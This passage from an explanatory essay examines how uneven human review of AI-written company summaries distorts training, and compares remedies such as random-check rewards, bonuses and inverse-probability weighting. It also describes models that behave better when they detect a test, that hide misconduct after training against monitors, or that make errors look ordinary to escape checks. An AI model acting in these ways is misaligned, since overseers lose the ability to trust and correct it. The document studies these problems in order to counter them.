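But people can prefer the more typical of two equally correct responses and still prefer an unusual truth to a typical error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters choose a correct response over a wrong one 4 times out of 5 when both are equally typical, and a typical response over an unusual one 3 times out of 5 when both are equally correct. If the two effects combine in the way reward models usually assume, the odds that raters choose a correct but unusual response over a wrong but typical one are 4 to 1 divided by 3 to 2, which is 8 to 3, or about 73% of the time. The wrong response would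 usually win only if typicality influenced raters more than correctness did, which could happen on questions where they can hardly tell which answer is correct.

Typicality bias may also weaken the measures of surprise that a firm relies on. Some models give much less varied answers after training on human preferences, an effect called mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that training a model to imitate examples preserved variety, while training it directly on people's choices between responses reduced it. After training on those choices, a model's repeated answers all meant the same thing on 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so semantic entropy can't detect errors on those questions.

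Training data, as well as raters, can make a model's outputs more alike. Some models keep writing stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse, and Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training. But training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and the task.

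Even when a model's answers have become less varied, it may still be able to produce the missing ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a technique in which a user asks a model for several responses at once, with a probability for each. A reviewer could use it to get alternative readings of a set of accounts. The model generates the probabilities itself, so they may be inaccurate.

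Researchers could test surprise-triggered checking directly by training several copies of one model on questions with known answers and checking the same number of answers from each copy. They would check surprising answers most often for some copies and choose answers at random for the others. They could then compare the copies on new questions whose correct answers are surprising. If the example of the tripled revenue is a good guide, the first group should do worse on those questions, even if it does better overall.

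### Models that respond to being checked

All of this could happen to a model that has no information about its reviewers. A capable model might also detect from its instructions or surroundings that someone is testing it, and behave better during the test. The two problems can produce the same ordinary-looking errors, but they have different causes.

Changing what a model is told about checks, without training it further, is one way to distinguish a response to that information from a habit that training has strengthened. If the model's error rate rises as soon as it is told that nobody will review its work, it is responding to the information. A habit would continue whatever the model was told, and it would also continue after the firm changed its checking policy, until new training weakened it.

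The problems can also combine, because in experiments, training models against monitors has sometimes made their misconduct harder to see instead of stopping it.

A firm can deal with the trained habit by changing what it rewards, but that may do little about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Reviewers need to check such a model in ways it can't distinguish from ordinary use, because even a perfect score on a recognisable test would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

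### Keeping check results out of training

The simplest response to the trained habit is to stop using check results as rewards. The firm would still correct or discard bad summaries before they reached clients, but it wouldn't pass the reviewers' verdicts to whoever trains the assistant. A true report of a tripling could then fail a check without making such reports rarer.

The obvious drawback is that the assistant doesn't learn from the errors that reviewers find. The separation is also easy to break by accident. If the developer later trains a new version on the summaries that clients received, the rejected ones will be missing, so the new version will be trained towards what reviewers accept. Choosing between two vendors by how many of their summaries pass review would have a similar effect over time.

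One compromise is to train the model only on the results of random checks. Suppose the firm checks a random 5% of all summaries for training and does its extra checks of surprising ones separately. In the random checks, a wrong summary has a 4.5% chance of rejection and a correct one has a 0.5% chance, regardless of how surprising it is. Correctly reporting a tripling then earns more reward, on average, than giving a false figure. The model would learn slowly, because a wrong surprising summary would lose its reward only 4.5% of the time, compared with 72% before. But the extra checks would still catch most of those summaries before clients saw them.

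OpenAI has proposed this kind of separation for a model's step-by-step reasoning. On September 28, 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, which are models whose scores help determine the reward. If graders can't see the reasoning, they can't directly reward a model for making it look good, and it stays more useful to the people and programs that monitor it.

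The guidelines keep some checks in training. They recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a test environment, so what a model does still affects its reward. They also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds beyond which work should not proceed. The recommendations cover reinforcement learning and don't address how companies use the finished models.

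A developer that intends to hide a model's reasoning from graders can still expose it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including whether the mistake had made the models harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating during training how well monitors could detect unsafe behaviour. This evaluation matters because a rule about what graders see protects the reasoning only if developers follow it, and even then the rule doesn't protect against final answers that look ordinary but are wrong.

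### Rewarding surprising outputs that pass

If the firm does want to train on all its checks, it can pay a bonus for surprising summaries that pass. This is the training version of giving a vendor credit for results that survive an audit. Suppose an accepted summary earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns nothing. A correct surprising summary has a 72% chance of being checked and passing, so a bonus of *b* raises its average reward from 0.92 to

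0.92 + 0.72*b*

A bonus of 0.05 would raise a correct surprising summary just above the 0.955 that a wrong ordinary-looking one earns, and a bonus of about 0.10 would raise it to the level of a correct ordinary-looking one. Wrong surprising summaries would gain very little, because only 8% of them pass a check.

Too large a bonus would make training favour summaries that were true but needlessly odd. With a bonus of 0.5, a correct surprising summary would earn an average of 1.28, so the assistant might lead with an unusual but trivial item from the accounts because reviewers would check it and find it correct. The bonus also doesn't discourage ordinary-looking errors about ordinary companies, which still earn nearly as much as the truth.

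Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would keep training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. If all agreeing responses earned the same reward, and all correcting responses earned another, the penalty would be the difference between the two. The proposal is still theoretical, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. They warn that real detectors are noisy, and that training against one risks teaching the model to exploit its mistakes. For company summaries, the firm would need a detector for ordinary-looking errors, which its reviewers already have trouble finding.

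### Weighting faults by the chance of a check

The firm can instead correct for the uneven checking. Whenever a check finds a fault, the developer divides the penalty by the probability that the summary would be checked. Statisticians use the same method, called inverse-probability weighting, when some people are more likely than others to end up in a survey. A fault in an ordinary-looking summary gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20, because reviewers check only one in 20 of these summaries. A fault in a surprising summary gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

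The table shows the effect if each fault has a basic penalty of 1. It includes the correct summaries that reviewers wrongly reject, because the developer would penalise those too.

| Summary | Average penalty without weights | Weight | Average penalty with weights | Standard deviation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and ordinary-looking | 0.005 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| Wrong and ordinary-looking | 0.045 | 20 | 0.9 | 4.15 |
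| Correct and surprising | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Wrong and surprising | 0.72 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

With weights, the average penalty is 0.9 for any wrong summary and 0.1 for any correct one, whether it looks surprising or ordinary. The firm would get the same averages if it checked everything. The assistant no longer gains, on average, by replacing a surprising truth with an ordinary-looking error.

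Weighting the penalties makes the training signal much noisier. Out of 1,000 wrong ordinary-looking summaries, about 955 get no penalty and 45 get a penalty of 20. The variance is about 55 times as high as for wrong surprising summaries, so the developer needs about 55 times as many examples to estimate the average penalty equally well. One correct summary in 200 also gets a penalty of 20, and in a short training run a few of these mistaken penalties could teach the assistant to avoid something it was doing right. The developer could reduce the noise by capping the weight at 5, but the average penalty for a wrong ordinary-looking summary would then fall to 0.225, and the assistant could again reduce its penalties by making wrong summaries look ordinary.

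The method also depends on knowing the real checking rates. If busy reviewers check only 2% of ordinary-looking summaries while the developer assumes 5%, the average penalty for an error falls from 0.9 to 0.36. The firm can avoid this by having a program choose which summaries to check and record the probability it used. If the firm never checks some kind of summary, weighting can't help, because there are no detected faults to apply the weight to.

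The weighting also doesn't correct for errors that reviewers look at and miss. People tend to accept results too readily when they expected them, so they might catch 90% of surprising errors but only 45% of ordinary-looking ones. The average weighted penalty for an ordinary-looking error would then be 0.45, half the penalty for a surprising one. The firm could measure this difference by planting known errors and adjust the weights to match, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

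If no check can detect a fault, the average penalty for it is zero, whatever weight the penalty is given. For example, if reviewers never look at the periods that accounts cover, they will never penalise the mistake in the ferry company's summary. Heavy penalties for the faults they do find would then make that mistake relatively more rewarding.
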